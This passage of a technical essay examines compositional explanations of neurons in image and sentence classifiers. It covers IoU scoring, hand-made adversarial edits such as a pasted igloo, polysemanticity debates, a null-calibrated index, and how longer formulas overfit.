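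Most of the concepts indicate whether a particular word from the 2,000 most common, or a part of speech such as a plural noun, appears in the premise or in the hypothesis. Four others indicate whether the two sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their words. Mu and Andreas also added an operator called NEIGHBORS, which is true if any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word is present.

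Many of the formulas look like crude shortcuts. Neuron 870 fires mainly when "man" is in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and its connection to the output pushes the network towards "contradiction". Its full formula also includes "eating", "dancing" and the absence of "woman", and scores 0.123. Mu and Andreas call the neuron gender-sensitive, which seems to describe it better than the formula does. For example, one pair that strongly activates it has "a guy" in the premise and "a woman" in the hypothesis, but the formula is false for that pair because the word "man" never appears.

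A formula can also have a high IoU and explain nothing. Neuron 473 scores 0.586, far above neuron 870, but Mu and Andreas mark its meaning as "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the premise and excludes "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the hypothesis. Nearly every pair meets those conditions. The neuron fires on more than half of all pairs, so almost any formula that is nearly always true would have a high IoU with it.

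The IoU for these neurons was still rising past 30 concepts, by which point few people could make sense of a formula anyway.

### Do well-explained neurons go with correct predictions?

As a first outside check, Mu and Andreas compared each neuron's IoU with the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that make the neuron fire. Higher IoU went with higher accuracy in the image network (r = 0.31) but with lower accuracy in the sentence network (r = −0.60). IoU accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy (r²) between image neurons and 36% between sentence neurons.

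Mu and Andreas attribute the opposite signs to the kinds of concepts involved. People labelled the images with objects and places that matter for recognising a scene, so a neuron that matches those labels is probably useful. The sentence concepts only cover which words appear and how much the two sentences overlap, and a rule about single words isn't enough to determine whether one sentence follows from another. If such a rule describes a neuron well, the neuron has probably learned a shortcut from biases in the training data, and the network makes more mistakes when the shortcut applies. A high IoU therefore doesn't show that a neuron helps the network make correct predictions.

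In the image network, the correlation grew as the formulas got longer. This is mild evidence that the extra concepts capture something real, because adding noise to the scores would normally weaken a correlation. But if a neuron fires for scenes that look very distinctive, it might match its labels closely and the network might classify those scenes correctly, without one causing the other.

The check also uses only one score per neuron, so it cannot show whether neuron 106 does not respond to football fields. Removing the clause that excludes them would barely change the neuron's score or its place in the correlation.

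### Using a formula to fool the network

The second check comes closer to testing individual clauses. In both networks, the neurons connect directly to the output, so the weight of each connection measures how strongly a neuron pushes towards a class. Mu and Andreas looked for neurons with a large weight for some class whose formula contained something out of place. They then built what they call a "copy-paste" adversarial example by hand to exploit it.

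One neuron that contributes to the class "clean room", for example, also fires for ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other changes worked in a similar way:

| Original scene | Change | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | add an igloo | clean room |
| street | add a cradle | fire escape |
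| forest path | add washing machines | viaduct |
| swimming hole | turn the water blue | grotto |

The same trick worked on the sentence network. Neuron 39 fires when "nobody" is in the hypothesis and makes the network more likely to answer "contradiction". The premise "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen" implies "The ladies are cooking", and the network classifies this pair correctly. Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true given the premise, and the network wrongly answered "contradiction". Adding "near a couch" to another hypothesis had the same effect, through a neuron whose formula contains words related to couches.

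These examples are more impressive than a higher IoU because Mu and Andreas used the formulas to choose changes to the inputs, and the changes worked. But they made the examples by hand and give no overall success rate, so we don't know how many attempts failed. For three of the image examples, they varied the size and position of the pasted object. If the object was too small, the prediction usually stayed the same. Once it was large enough, the igloo example worked quite reliably and the cradle example less so.

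The changed prediction supports the clause about igloos in particular, but Mu and Andreas did not compare the igloo with objects of the same size that are missing from the formula, so a large white tent might have had the same effect. They also measured the network's prediction, which depends on all 512 neurons, so the igloo may have changed it through other neurons.

The blue water example shows why the second gap matters. It tests an exclusion, since the neuron fires for water that is not blue. The change to "grotto" also happened in several of the other networks that Mu and Andreas tried, and they reasonably conclude that the networks learned the same bias from their shared training data. But AlexNet does not contain ResNet-18's neurons, so the effect cannot depend on that one neuron. The igloo example did not work consistently across the networks, which fits better with a quirk of ResNet-18.

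Mu and Andreas warn against treating the explanations as proof of causation. They also chose these clauses because they looked exploitable, and most clauses in most formulas were never tested this way.

### When "or" stands in for a missing word

A neuron can look polysemantic because the dataset has no label for the feature it detects. Mu and Andreas examined the images for a neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and saw that these otherwise unrelated objects all had vertical rails, which nobody had annotated. If the dataset had included a label for the rails, the search might have described the neuron with that label alone.

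If Mu and Andreas had gone only by the words in the formulas, they might have counted the 28 neurons in this group as polysemantic too, raising the total from 40 of the 128 neurons (31%) to 68 (53%). Some of those 40 may also respond to a pattern that nobody recognised. For example, the neuron that fires for bookcases and fire stations may respond to rows of parallel lines, since its longer formula includes garage doors, which have such rows, as shelves do. This is only a guess, but the formula can't rule it out.

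A formula may leave out the right concept even when the search could have used it. For neuron 32, the best single label is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. The best three-concept formula is "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", with an IoU of 0.058, and the ten-concept version adds telephone booths and circus tents. Mu and Andreas labelled the neuron "red things". The colour probably covers too many pixels on which the neuron does not fire, so a list of places that often contain large red areas overlaps better with the neuron's activations. A reader who saw only the formula would not know that colour was involved.

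But people can find something in common between almost any three objects, so the vertical rails could be mainly a pattern that the observer sees rather than one the neuron detects. Pictures of rails without the objects, and of the objects without rails, would test this directly. A rail detector should fire for a garden fence but not for a cradle with solid sides, while a neuron that responds to the three objects themselves should do the opposite. Mu and Andreas report no such test, so "vertical rails" remains a plausible interpretation.

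The same question applies to the most famous polysemantic neuron, which Olah and colleagues described in 2020 as firing for cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote that paper and now works at the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that they had misread the neuron. He now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If so, "cat OR car" was an indirect description of a feature that had no label. He would still need to explain why the images that Olah and colleagues generated to excite the neuron showed whiskers and car fronts separately. Bare V shapes would be a fairer test than either kind of image.

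In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes a much broader working hypothesis about image and language models. His preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and roughly another 7% have two related jobs. He notes that these shares depend on how far one looks into the weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing", a judgement Mu and Andreas also had to make.

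Cammarata also describes neurons that fit neither explanation of an OR. One first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A list is the correct description of this neuron, since the three items share no single feature. The list is not arbitrary, though, because each item grew out of the one before it. He thinks most of the apparent polysemanticity that remains is of this kind. A formula found after training lists the items but does not show how the neuron came to detect them.

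Other researchers have been sceptical. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay. Potts and Hilton mostly object to the claim about understanding whole networks, and the V shape could be correct even if that claim is too optimistic.

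### Polysemantic according to whose concepts?

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* generalizes this problem by defining a concept as a set of inputs. The inputs that activate a neuron therefore form a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. A neuron is then polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. The same neuron could need three labels in one vocabulary and only one in another.

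The experiments behind this argument used 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B and labels for the first letter of each word or word fragment. For each letter, the study selected the narrowest neuron that fired on at least 70% of the matching fragments. That neuron's activations matched the letter closely in only 5% of cases. The neuron for "b", for instance, also fires for "getBean" and "listBox". It seems to respond to something like a "b" near the start, a coherent pattern that the labels did not include.

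Taken to the extreme, the argument would make polysemanticity disappear, because if every set of inputs is a concept, then a neuron that fires for dice and poetry also responds to a single concept. In practice, we want to know whether some shorter description predicts the neuron's response to new inputs better than a list of the things it fires for. "A letter near the start" could pass that test, but "dice or poetry" fails because it is no shorter than the list.

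Language models offer a case where researchers can name the hidden feature and measure its effect. A neuron that fires for both "lender" and "riverside" seems to mix two unrelated ideas, but it may simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this happens in nine language models, using 407 words with several meanings. They compared the neurons that two sentences activate under four conditions:

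| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | both shared | only the word shared |
| **Different word** | only the meaning shared | nothing shared |

If neurons responded mainly to meaning, sentences that share only a meaning should activate more similar neurons than sentences that share only a word. In all nine models, Ait Hou and Hwa found the reverse. They express the difference as a ratio:

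$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{O_{\text{word only}} - O_{\text{meaning only}}}{O_{\text{both}} - O_{\text{neither}}}$$

Here $O$ is the average overlap in activations under each condition. A ratio above zero means that sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so the effect weakened with depth but did not disappear.

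Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at neurons that a standard measure flags as polysemantic. In about 57% of the input pairs that activated such a neuron, both inputs contained the same word form. That figure applies only to tests built from words with several meanings, so it does not mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are misclassified. When they corrected the measure for GPT-2, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the flagged neurons lost the label. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covers only the clearest detectors of word forms. Most of the flagged neurons kept the label, and shared words explain only part of the problem.

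### Looking at what a neuron does

Every formula in this field describes when a neuron fires, but a neuron can seem simpler or more complicated if we look at its effect on the network. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. A formula based on those inputs would have to join computer security and the Bible with an OR. In both cases, however, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce the word "John", which is the name of the Gospel's author and the first word in the name of the tool, John the Ripper.

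Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, which most people would still call polysemantic.

*NeuronScope* (2026), however, offers evidence that a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has several distinct triggers. It split the text that activates the neuron into short pieces, which fell into several well-separated groups, each with its own meaning or structure. But the groups are based on similarity as measured by a separate model, and that similarity need not match what the neuron responds to. The same method could put cradles, buses and fire escapes in three separate groups even if the neuron responded only to their rails.

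One way round this is to group a neuron's firings by the computation that produced them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, does this by tracing the parts of the network that make a neuron fire and clustering them into "modes". If the rails explanation is right, much the same computation should produce the neuron's response to all three objects. One neuron in the study responds to "Colorado" and has a rare second mode for "tornado". The two words have unrelated meanings but both end in "ado", so even with this method, deciding whether the neuron is mixed takes some care.

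### Comparing a neuron with chance

All of these disputes rely on somebody's judgement about which concepts belong together. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to replace that judgement with a score and to compare the score with what chance would produce. They applied it to ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

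1. Find the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Convert each patch into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, so that patches with similar content end up close together.
3. Sort the patches into between two and five clusters, and measure how well separated the clusters are. This gives the score $S$.
4. Measure how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images, which gives $Q$.
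5. Compare each cluster with 1,602 short text descriptions. The gap between the best match and the second best shows how clearly the cluster can be named, and the average gap is $D$.
6. Repeat each measurement 20 times on randomised data to find the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ expected by chance.

Each raw score $X$ then becomes a number between 0 and 1, and the index is the product of the three:

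$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(X-\mu)/\sigma}}, \qquad \mathrm{PSI} = \hat{S}\cdot\hat{Q}\cdot\hat{D}$$

A score at chance level becomes 0.5, so a neuron with no structure should have an index of about 0.5³ = 0.125. Because the scores are multiplied, a neuron needs well-separated clusters that also match classes and have clear names to get a high index.

Gupta and Kumar use AUROC to report how well the index separates real neurons from randomised ones. AUROC is the probability that the real neuron scores higher when one of each is picked at random. Guessing would give 0.5.

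| Score | Last block of layers | Block before it |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |
| Separation of clusters ($\hat{S}$) | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| Match with classes ($\hat{Q}$) | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| Clear names ($\hat{D}$) | 0.874 | 0.820 |

Using a chance baseline is better than reporting IoU without one, but the baseline for $S$ has a serious problem. Gupta and Kumar say they produce it by rotating all the patches together in CLIP's space. They note that a rotation preserves the distances between patches, so it should also preserve the separation of the clusters. If their description is accurate, every neuron should score close to 0.5, and the perfect 1.000 in the table must have some other source. The baseline for $Q$ shuffles the cluster labels, which avoids this problem, so the results for $Q$ are easier to trust.

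The other two scores also measure something weaker than polysemanticity. $D$ measures whether each cluster has a clear name but doesn't compare clusters, so two clusters with the same name could both score well. $Q$ could be high for a neuron that fires only for dogs if its clusters separate the breeds. A high index therefore shows that the patches that activate a neuron most strongly fall into recognisable groups, but not that those groups are unrelated.

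Which neurons look most polysemantic also depends heavily on the settings and on the model that supplies the names. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per neuron instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the old one. When they changed the text part of CLIP, the old and new values of $D$ had a correlation of about 0.21.

They also ran an experiment with better controls than the igloo one. For ten neurons with a high index, they replaced the patch that activated each neuron most and measured the neuron's own activation. A patch from the same cluster raised it by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's usual range. A patch chosen for an unrelated neuron lowered it, and a patch from the right cluster in the wrong place had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the content of the patches drives the neurons, at least for the ten they tested.

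Their interpretation fits less well with the finding that a patch from the neuron's other cluster also lowered the activation, although it was among the 50 patches that activate the neuron most strongly in their original images. If the neuron had two independent triggers, either one should activate it. The surroundings of the patch may matter, or the second cluster may be a weaker trigger than the first. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It would not settle the case of the vertical rails either, because Gupta and Kumar only swapped patches that the neuron already responded to. To find out whether a neuron has one trigger or several, researchers would need to test it on images that contain the suspected common feature but none of the objects in the formula.

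## Why does a longer formula nearly always score higher?

Mu and Andreas found that mean IoU rose steadily as they allowed longer formulas, and part of that rise is simple arithmetic. A search that allows ten concepts can still return a formula with one or two, so it can choose from every formula that a stricter limit would allow, and many more. In the notation from earlier,

$$\mathcal{L}^{N}\subseteq\mathcal{L}^{N+1}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{L\in\mathcal{L}^{N+1}}\mathrm{IoU}(k,L)\ \ge\ \max_{L\in\mathcal{L}^{N}}\mathrm{IoU}(k,L)$$

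Allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best score, whatever the neuron responds to. This also holds for beam search as Makinwa and colleagues describe it, because their version adds each new batch of formulas to the old ones before picking the best. Even a search that had to use all ten concepts would rarely score lower, because it could add an exclusion that never applies, such as "AND NOT ball pit" in a formula about rivers.

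Mu and Andreas report that the increase in score from one concept to ten is statistically significant, with a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The test shows that the increase is real but does not explain what causes it.

The arithmetic explains only why scores do not fall. Scores rise for nearly every neuron because an extra clause has to contribute very little to raise them.

### When an extra clause raises the score

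Write the current IoU as $I/U$, with $I$ shared pixels and a union of $U$ pixels. Now add "OR D", which brings in $i$ new shared pixels and $e$ new unshared ones. The shared pixels were already part of the union, because the neuron fires there, so the union grows only by $e$. The score rises if

$$\frac{I+i}{U+e} > \frac{I}{U}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}$$

An exclusion works the other way round. If "AND NOT D" removes $i$ shared pixels and $e$ unshared ones, the score rises if

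$$\frac{I-i}{U-e} > \frac{I}{U}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{i}{e} < \frac{I}{U}$$

"AND D" removes the pixels outside D, so the condition for exclusions applies to those pixels. In the earlier river example, adding "river" had a ratio of 20/60 = 0.33, above the current IoU of 0.11, and removing "blue" had a ratio of 5/90 = 0.06, below the current IoU of 0.15. Both changes raised the score.

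The same condition appears in work on classifiers. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) studies where a classifier that scores each item should set the cut-off between "yes" and "no" to maximise F1. F1 is a common accuracy measure that always ranks candidates in the same order as IoU. The paper proves that the best cut-off includes a group of items only if the group's ratio of correct to incorrect items is at least the IoU of the best classifier.

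The condition is easier to picture as a share. An OR clause raises the score if the neuron fires on more than $\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$ of the pixels it adds:

| Current IoU | Share of the new pixels on which the neuron must fire |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 9.1% |
| 0.17 | 14.5% |
| 0.50 | 33.3% |

Typical formulas score between 0.05 and 0.10, so a clause can raise the score even if the neuron is inactive on more than nine-tenths of what the clause adds. The share on which the neuron must be active is lowest for the neurons that the current formula describes worst. This required share rises as the formula improves, which is one reason later concepts raise the score less than early ones. For neuron 106, the sports-field neuron, it was 4.7% when the formula was just "bullring" and had tripled by the tenth concept.

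The rule also affects how we should read exclusions. Neuron 106's formula ends with "AND NOT football field AND NOT railing". When the search added "AND NOT football field", the IoU was between 0.121 and 0.169, so the exclusion would have raised the score if the neuron fired on less than about 11% of the excluded pixels, and perhaps even if it fired on as many as 14%. The formula would therefore still exclude football fields if the neuron fired on a tenth of those pixels, which is 20 times its average rate. The clause means that the neuron responds to football fields less than the rest of the formula would suggest, not that it ignores them.

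Even a low bar is well above the average firing rate expected by chance. A neuron fires at 0.5% of all positions, so even at an IoU of 0.05, an OR clause raises the score only if the neuron fires about ten times as often as usual on the pixels the clause adds. If a common concept is unrelated to the neuron and spread over thousands of photographs, the neuron will fire on close to 0.5% of the concept's pixels, so adding the concept will not raise the score.

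If a neuron fired at random, independently at each pixel, every OR clause would raise its score on average, and the best formula would cover the whole dataset. Lipton and colleagues prove the equivalent result for classifiers, that one with no information does best by answering "yes" to everything. But the random neuron's score would only approach 0.005, a tenth of what real formulas reach, so evenly spread noise cannot account for those scores. An unrelated clause can enter a formula only if its concept is rare enough, or its pixels clustered enough, for luck to matter.

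### A clause that gets in by luck

Suppose the search has reached "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which shares 45 pixels with the neuron's active region, and the union of the two is 240 pixels. Railings cover 40 pixels that the formula doesn't, and the neuron fires on 7 of them, all in one photograph.

| Formula | Shared with neuron | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 45 | 240 | 0.188 |
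| ((water OR river) AND NOT blue) OR railing | 52 | 273 | 0.190 |

The ratio for the new clause is 7/33 = 0.21, just above the current IoU, so the search adds "railing" to the formula. With six shared pixels instead of seven, the score would have dropped to 0.186 and the search would have left it out. The decision depends on one pixel, which may lie at the blurred edge of the neuron's activation.

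Seven out of 40 is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. If they were, and each had a 0.5% chance of being on, we would see seven or more about once in 800 million tries. But for an image 224 pixels wide, ResNet-18's last convolutional layer produces a grid of only 7 × 7 values, so after enlargement one high value switches on a group of neighbouring pixels. These pixels also show the same railing in the same light, next to the same river, so anything else in the scene that activates the neuron affects them together.

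Counting photographs is more realistic. Suppose the 40 railing pixels form four patches of ten pixels, each in a different photograph. On average, the neuron is active at any given spot in one photograph out of 200, and a region of activity that reaches a small patch will usually cover most of it. The chance that the activity covers most of at least one of the four patches is therefore about 2%. If a search tried a thousand unrelated concepts of this kind, about 20 would match this well by luck, and the search would be likely to pick one of them. Someone reading the result could still think of a reason why a river neuron should respond to railings.

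Real datasets contain many concepts this rare. Makinwa and colleagues kept every concept with at least five samples. If a formula has an IoU of 0.06 and does not already cover the five photographs with a particular scene label, adding that label would raise the score as long as the neuron fired on a little over a quarter of one photograph.

But such a clause would raise the score only slightly. The top 0.5% of activations covers an area equal to about 111 photographs, so half a photograph of extra overlap might raise the IoU from 0.060 to 0.061. Such chance overlap could easily explain the gain for neuron 0, whose score rose from 0.106 to 0.107 with seven more concepts. It is a poor explanation for neuron 106, whose score rose from 0.049 to 0.121 with two more concepts, because a gain that large would require chance overlap in many photographs.

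### Why the best of many scores is too high

The railing clause would be less suspicious if somebody had proposed it before looking at the data. A search tries thousands of clauses and keeps the highest score, and the highest score has usually had some luck. In terms of the measured similarity between neuron $f$ and concept $c$ on dataset $D$,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_c \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D)\Big]\ \ge\ \max_c\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D)\Big]$$

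The left side is the average winning score over many possible datasets, and the right side is the average score of the truly best formula. The two sides are equal only if the same formula would win on every dataset. Suppose a thousand candidates are equally good and their measured scores vary independently around the true value, following a bell curve. The winning score will then be about 3.2 standard deviations too high on average. With 33,000 candidates, roughly the number that beam search scores at each new length, it will be about 4.1 standard deviations too high. Real candidates overlap a good deal, so the effect is smaller but still present.

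*Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) traces three familiar failures of learning programs to this mechanism: overfitting, picking the wrong attribute, and searching so widely that the result gets worse. The last is a particular concern for the exact search.

Building a formula one clause at a time makes the problem worse. *Overfitting Explained* (1997) describes algorithms that repeatedly find the best of several components and then test whether it is good enough to add to the model. The usual tests assume a single candidate, so the best of many will often pass by luck, and the algorithm will add components that it should have left out. Beam search for neuron formulas doesn't apply a test. It accepts the extension with the highest IoU, however small the gain.

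IoU also seems more vulnerable to chance matches than some other scores. Lipton and colleagues simulated a classifier whose outputs were pure noise and chose the cut-off with the highest F1 on a million examples, repeating this 10,000 times for each frequency of positive examples. The right answer was always to label everything positive. When positives were rare, the chosen cut-off usually labelled only a small fraction of the examples as positive, because a few of the highest-scoring examples happened to be positive and this gave a higher F1. Accuracy is less prone to this problem. The equivalent in a neuron search is a rare concept that coincides with the neuron in one or two photographs.

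A longer limit gives the search far more formulas to compare, so the winning score would rise with length even if the extra concepts were worthless. Jensen and Cohen discuss several remedies:

- Bonferroni adjustment demands stronger evidence in proportion to the number of comparisons.
- Randomisation testing runs the same search on scrambled data to see how high a score chance can produce.
- Cross-validation scores each result on data that the search did not use.

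Mu and Andreas used none of these to decide how many concepts a formula should have.

### Detection accuracy

Makinwa and colleagues approached the problem from another direction, by scoring the finished formulas with a different measure. They call it detection accuracy, and it is the share of photographs containing the formula in which the neuron fires on it:

$$\mathrm{DetAcc} = \frac{\text{photographs where the neuron's mask overlaps the formula's mask}}{\text{photographs where the formula's mask is on anywhere}}$$

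If 200 photographs contain regions that match the formula, and the neuron's mask overlaps those regions in 120 of the photographs, detection accuracy is 0.6. Covering a corner of a river counts as much as covering all of it.

They compared the best single label with the best formula of up to three concepts for every neuron in the last layer of four networks:

| Network | Neurons | Longer formula has higher IoU | Longer formula has higher detection accuracy | Single label has higher detection accuracy |
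|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 60.9% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45.3% | 53.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 42.8% | 56.5% |

The detection accuracy percentages leave out a few ties. In the IoU column, three networks have one exception each. These exceptions should be impossible if shorter formulas stay available, so they probably come from an implementation detail.

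When Makinwa and colleagues extended the formulas for ResNet-18 to ten concepts, mean IoU generally kept rising and mean detection accuracy generally fell. They conclude that detection accuracy is higher for a longer formula only when the added length is justified. But this pattern may come from how detection accuracy is calculated. If a concept added with OR appears in different photographs from the rest of the formula, the new detection accuracy is a weighted average of the old value and the value for the new concept, so it can rise only if the neuron detects the new concept more consistently than it detects the existing formula.

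That bar is much higher, because the neuron in ResNet-18 touches its single label in 58% of the label's photographs on average, and a new concept would typically have to do better than that. The railing clause, which matches in one photograph out of four, would fail, and so would a real second trigger that the neuron detected only half the time. An even split between short and long formulas therefore doesn't show that the measure is fair to both.

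### Links to the network's accuracy

Makinwa and colleagues also tested which measure correlates more strongly with how often the network predicts correctly. For each neuron, they took the photographs where it fires and the photographs that match its formula. They measured the network's accuracy on photographs in either set and on photographs in both, then correlated these accuracies with each measure. With formulas of length 3, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.49 for detection accuracy, and 0.27 and 0.12 for IoU. With single labels, the correlations for detection accuracy were higher, at 0.36 and 0.58. As the formulas grew to ten concepts, the correlations for detection accuracy generally fell and those for IoU generally rose, but those for detection accuracy remained higher.

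They take this as evidence that the extra concepts matter less to the network's predictions. But in Mu and Andreas's sentence network, the best-described neurons were associated with more mistakes, so high network accuracy doesn't indicate a good description.

Scene labels may also favour detection accuracy in this comparison. A scene's mask covers the entire picture, so a neuron that fires anywhere in a picture of a bakery counts as detecting the bakery. La Rosa and colleagues note that most of the single labels are scenes. Scenes are also close to the categories the network learned to recognise. A neuron with a scene label could therefore have high detection accuracy and be associated with high network accuracy, even if the label described it badly.

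### Using detection accuracy in the search

If detection accuracy is a better measure, the obvious next step is to choose formulas by it. Makinwa and colleagues tried this in two ways on ResNet-18:

1. **Selection.** The beam still contains the formulas with the highest IoU, but the search picks the one with the highest detection accuracy and continues until that number stops improving.
2. **Stopping.** The search picks formulas by IoU as usual and uses detection accuracy only to decide when to stop.

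With selection, 438 of the 512 neurons (86%) received a single label. The search finds the most consistently detected concept at the start, and hardly anything can improve on it. The correlations with the network's accuracy also fell:

| How the search chose the formula | IoU, either set | Detection accuracy, either set | IoU, both sets | Detection accuracy, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By IoU, length 3 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
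| Selection by detection accuracy | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| By IoU, stopped by detection accuracy | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.53 |

Makinwa and colleagues reasonably conclude that detection accuracy should not be used to choose formulas in this way. Selection bias may be part of the reason, because high detection accuracy is weaker evidence for a formula when the search selected the formula for that accuracy.

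The stopping rule gave more varied lengths, and 245 neurons (48%) received a single label. Makinwa and colleagues inspected these by hand and found that for 179 of them, the single label already expressed the theme of the longer formula. For the other 66, the longer formulas had not improved detection accuracy. The rule could spare readers many unnecessary concepts, but it improves the correlations only modestly. With 512 neurons, a change from 0.33 to 0.34 is meaningless, and the change from 0.49 to 0.53 is only slightly more meaningful.

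The rule also ends the search at the first length that brings no improvement, even if adding one more concept after that would have helped. Makinwa and colleagues suggest allowing a small tolerance, perhaps one that shrinks as the formula grows.

### What detection accuracy leaves out

The name "detection accuracy" has since changed its meaning. La Rosa and colleagues use it for the share of the formula's pixels on which the neuron fires, and call the original count of photographs "sample coverage". They add "activation coverage", the share of the neuron's firing that the formula covers. They also warn that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially, and recommend looking at several measures together. The table shows how the averages changed from single labels to formulas of length 3:

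| Measure | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Sample coverage (photographs) | 0.58 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.51 |
| Detection accuracy (pixels) | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.15 → 0.13 |
| Activation coverage | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.07 → 0.11 |

For ResNet-18, detection accuracy falls with formula length if we count photographs and rises if we count pixels, so the choice of unit can reverse the conclusion. The AlexNet figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which the longer formula had the higher photograph count for 61% of neurons. Perhaps the count fell sharply for the other neurons, or the 50 neurons in the later sample were unusual.

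AlexNet's IoU rose even though both of the pixel-based shares fell on average. This is possible because IoU is low whenever either share is low. Suppose a label covers 30% of the pixels where a neuron fires, but the neuron fires on only 2% of the label's pixels. The IoU is then 0.019. If both shares were 16%, their average would be the same, but the IoU would be 0.087. Longer formulas may therefore gain much of their score by correcting labels that were far too broad or far too narrow. That would be a real improvement in the description, although the formula would still miss most of the neuron's behaviour.

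The last row of the table shows that even with three concepts, the average formula for ResNet-18 covers only 15% of the neuron's strongest activations. Detection accuracy leaves out the other 85%, whether we count photographs or pixels, because we measure it only where the formula is true. Precision had the same weakness in the pets example.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested this weakness by randomly deleting half of a concept's labels and checking whether a measure's score fell by more than 0.001, as it should when a description becomes too narrow. Across neurons from eight vision and language settings, IoU fell in 94% of cases, but precision fell in only 46%. Precision is detection accuracy computed over pixels, and the version that counts photographs has the same form. For ideal neurons that matched their concept exactly, precision never fell, because the neuron still fired everywhere the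 remaining labels applied. When they added random labels until the concept was twice its size, both measures fell almost every time. Detection accuracy therefore reliably penalizes descriptions that are too broad but often misses ones that are too narrow. When it scores a short formula above a longer one, that is weak evidence that the extra concepts are spurious.

Detection accuracy can also reward overfitting. The formula "animal AND NOT bear AND NOT monkey AND NOT flamingo" merely lists the exceptions among six pictures, but each exclusion raises the detection accuracy, from 0.5 for "animal" alone to 0.6, 0.75 and finally 1. The stopping rule would have accepted all three exclusions. Makinwa and colleagues computed detection accuracy on the same photographs that the search had used, so their results can't rule out this kind of overfitting.

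An inflated score shows only that overfitting is possible. If the seven railing pixels had come from seven different photographs, the IoU would still have risen from 0.188 to 0.190, but the evidence that the neuron responds to railings would have been much stronger. The two cases have the same IoU, but testing the neuron on new photographs of railings could distinguish them.

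## Does the extra fit hold on data the search did not see?

In ResNet-18, mean IoU rises from 0.059 to 0.099 as formulas grow from one concept to ten, but Mu and Andreas measured both numbers on the images used in the search. Some of that rise could disappear on new images, and finding out how much would require scoring the formulas on images left out of the search.

### How to test for overfitting

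The test would work like this:

1. Divide the photographs at random into a search half and a test half. Keep each photograph whole, because neighbouring pixels show the same scene.
2. On the search half, set the neuron's threshold and find the best formula at each length from one to ten.
3. Apply the same threshold and the same formulas to the test half, and compute IoU there.
4. Repeat with other random splits and average over all the neurons in the layer.
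5. Plot the gap between the two scores against formula length.

Even a single label will usually score a little lower on the test half, because the search picked it from about a thousand candidates, so the change in the gap as formulas grow matters more than the gap itself. Both scores should rise together if the extra concepts describe the neuron. If the concepts only fit coincidences in the search half, the score there will rise while the score on the test half stays flat or falls.

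The earlier river neuron example shows how large the fall can be. Adding "OR railing" raised the score slightly because the neuron happened to fire on 7 of 40 railing pixels. If the test half has the same amounts of water, river and railing, and the neuron does not respond to railings, it will fire on about 0.5% of the railing pixels, which is less than one pixel.

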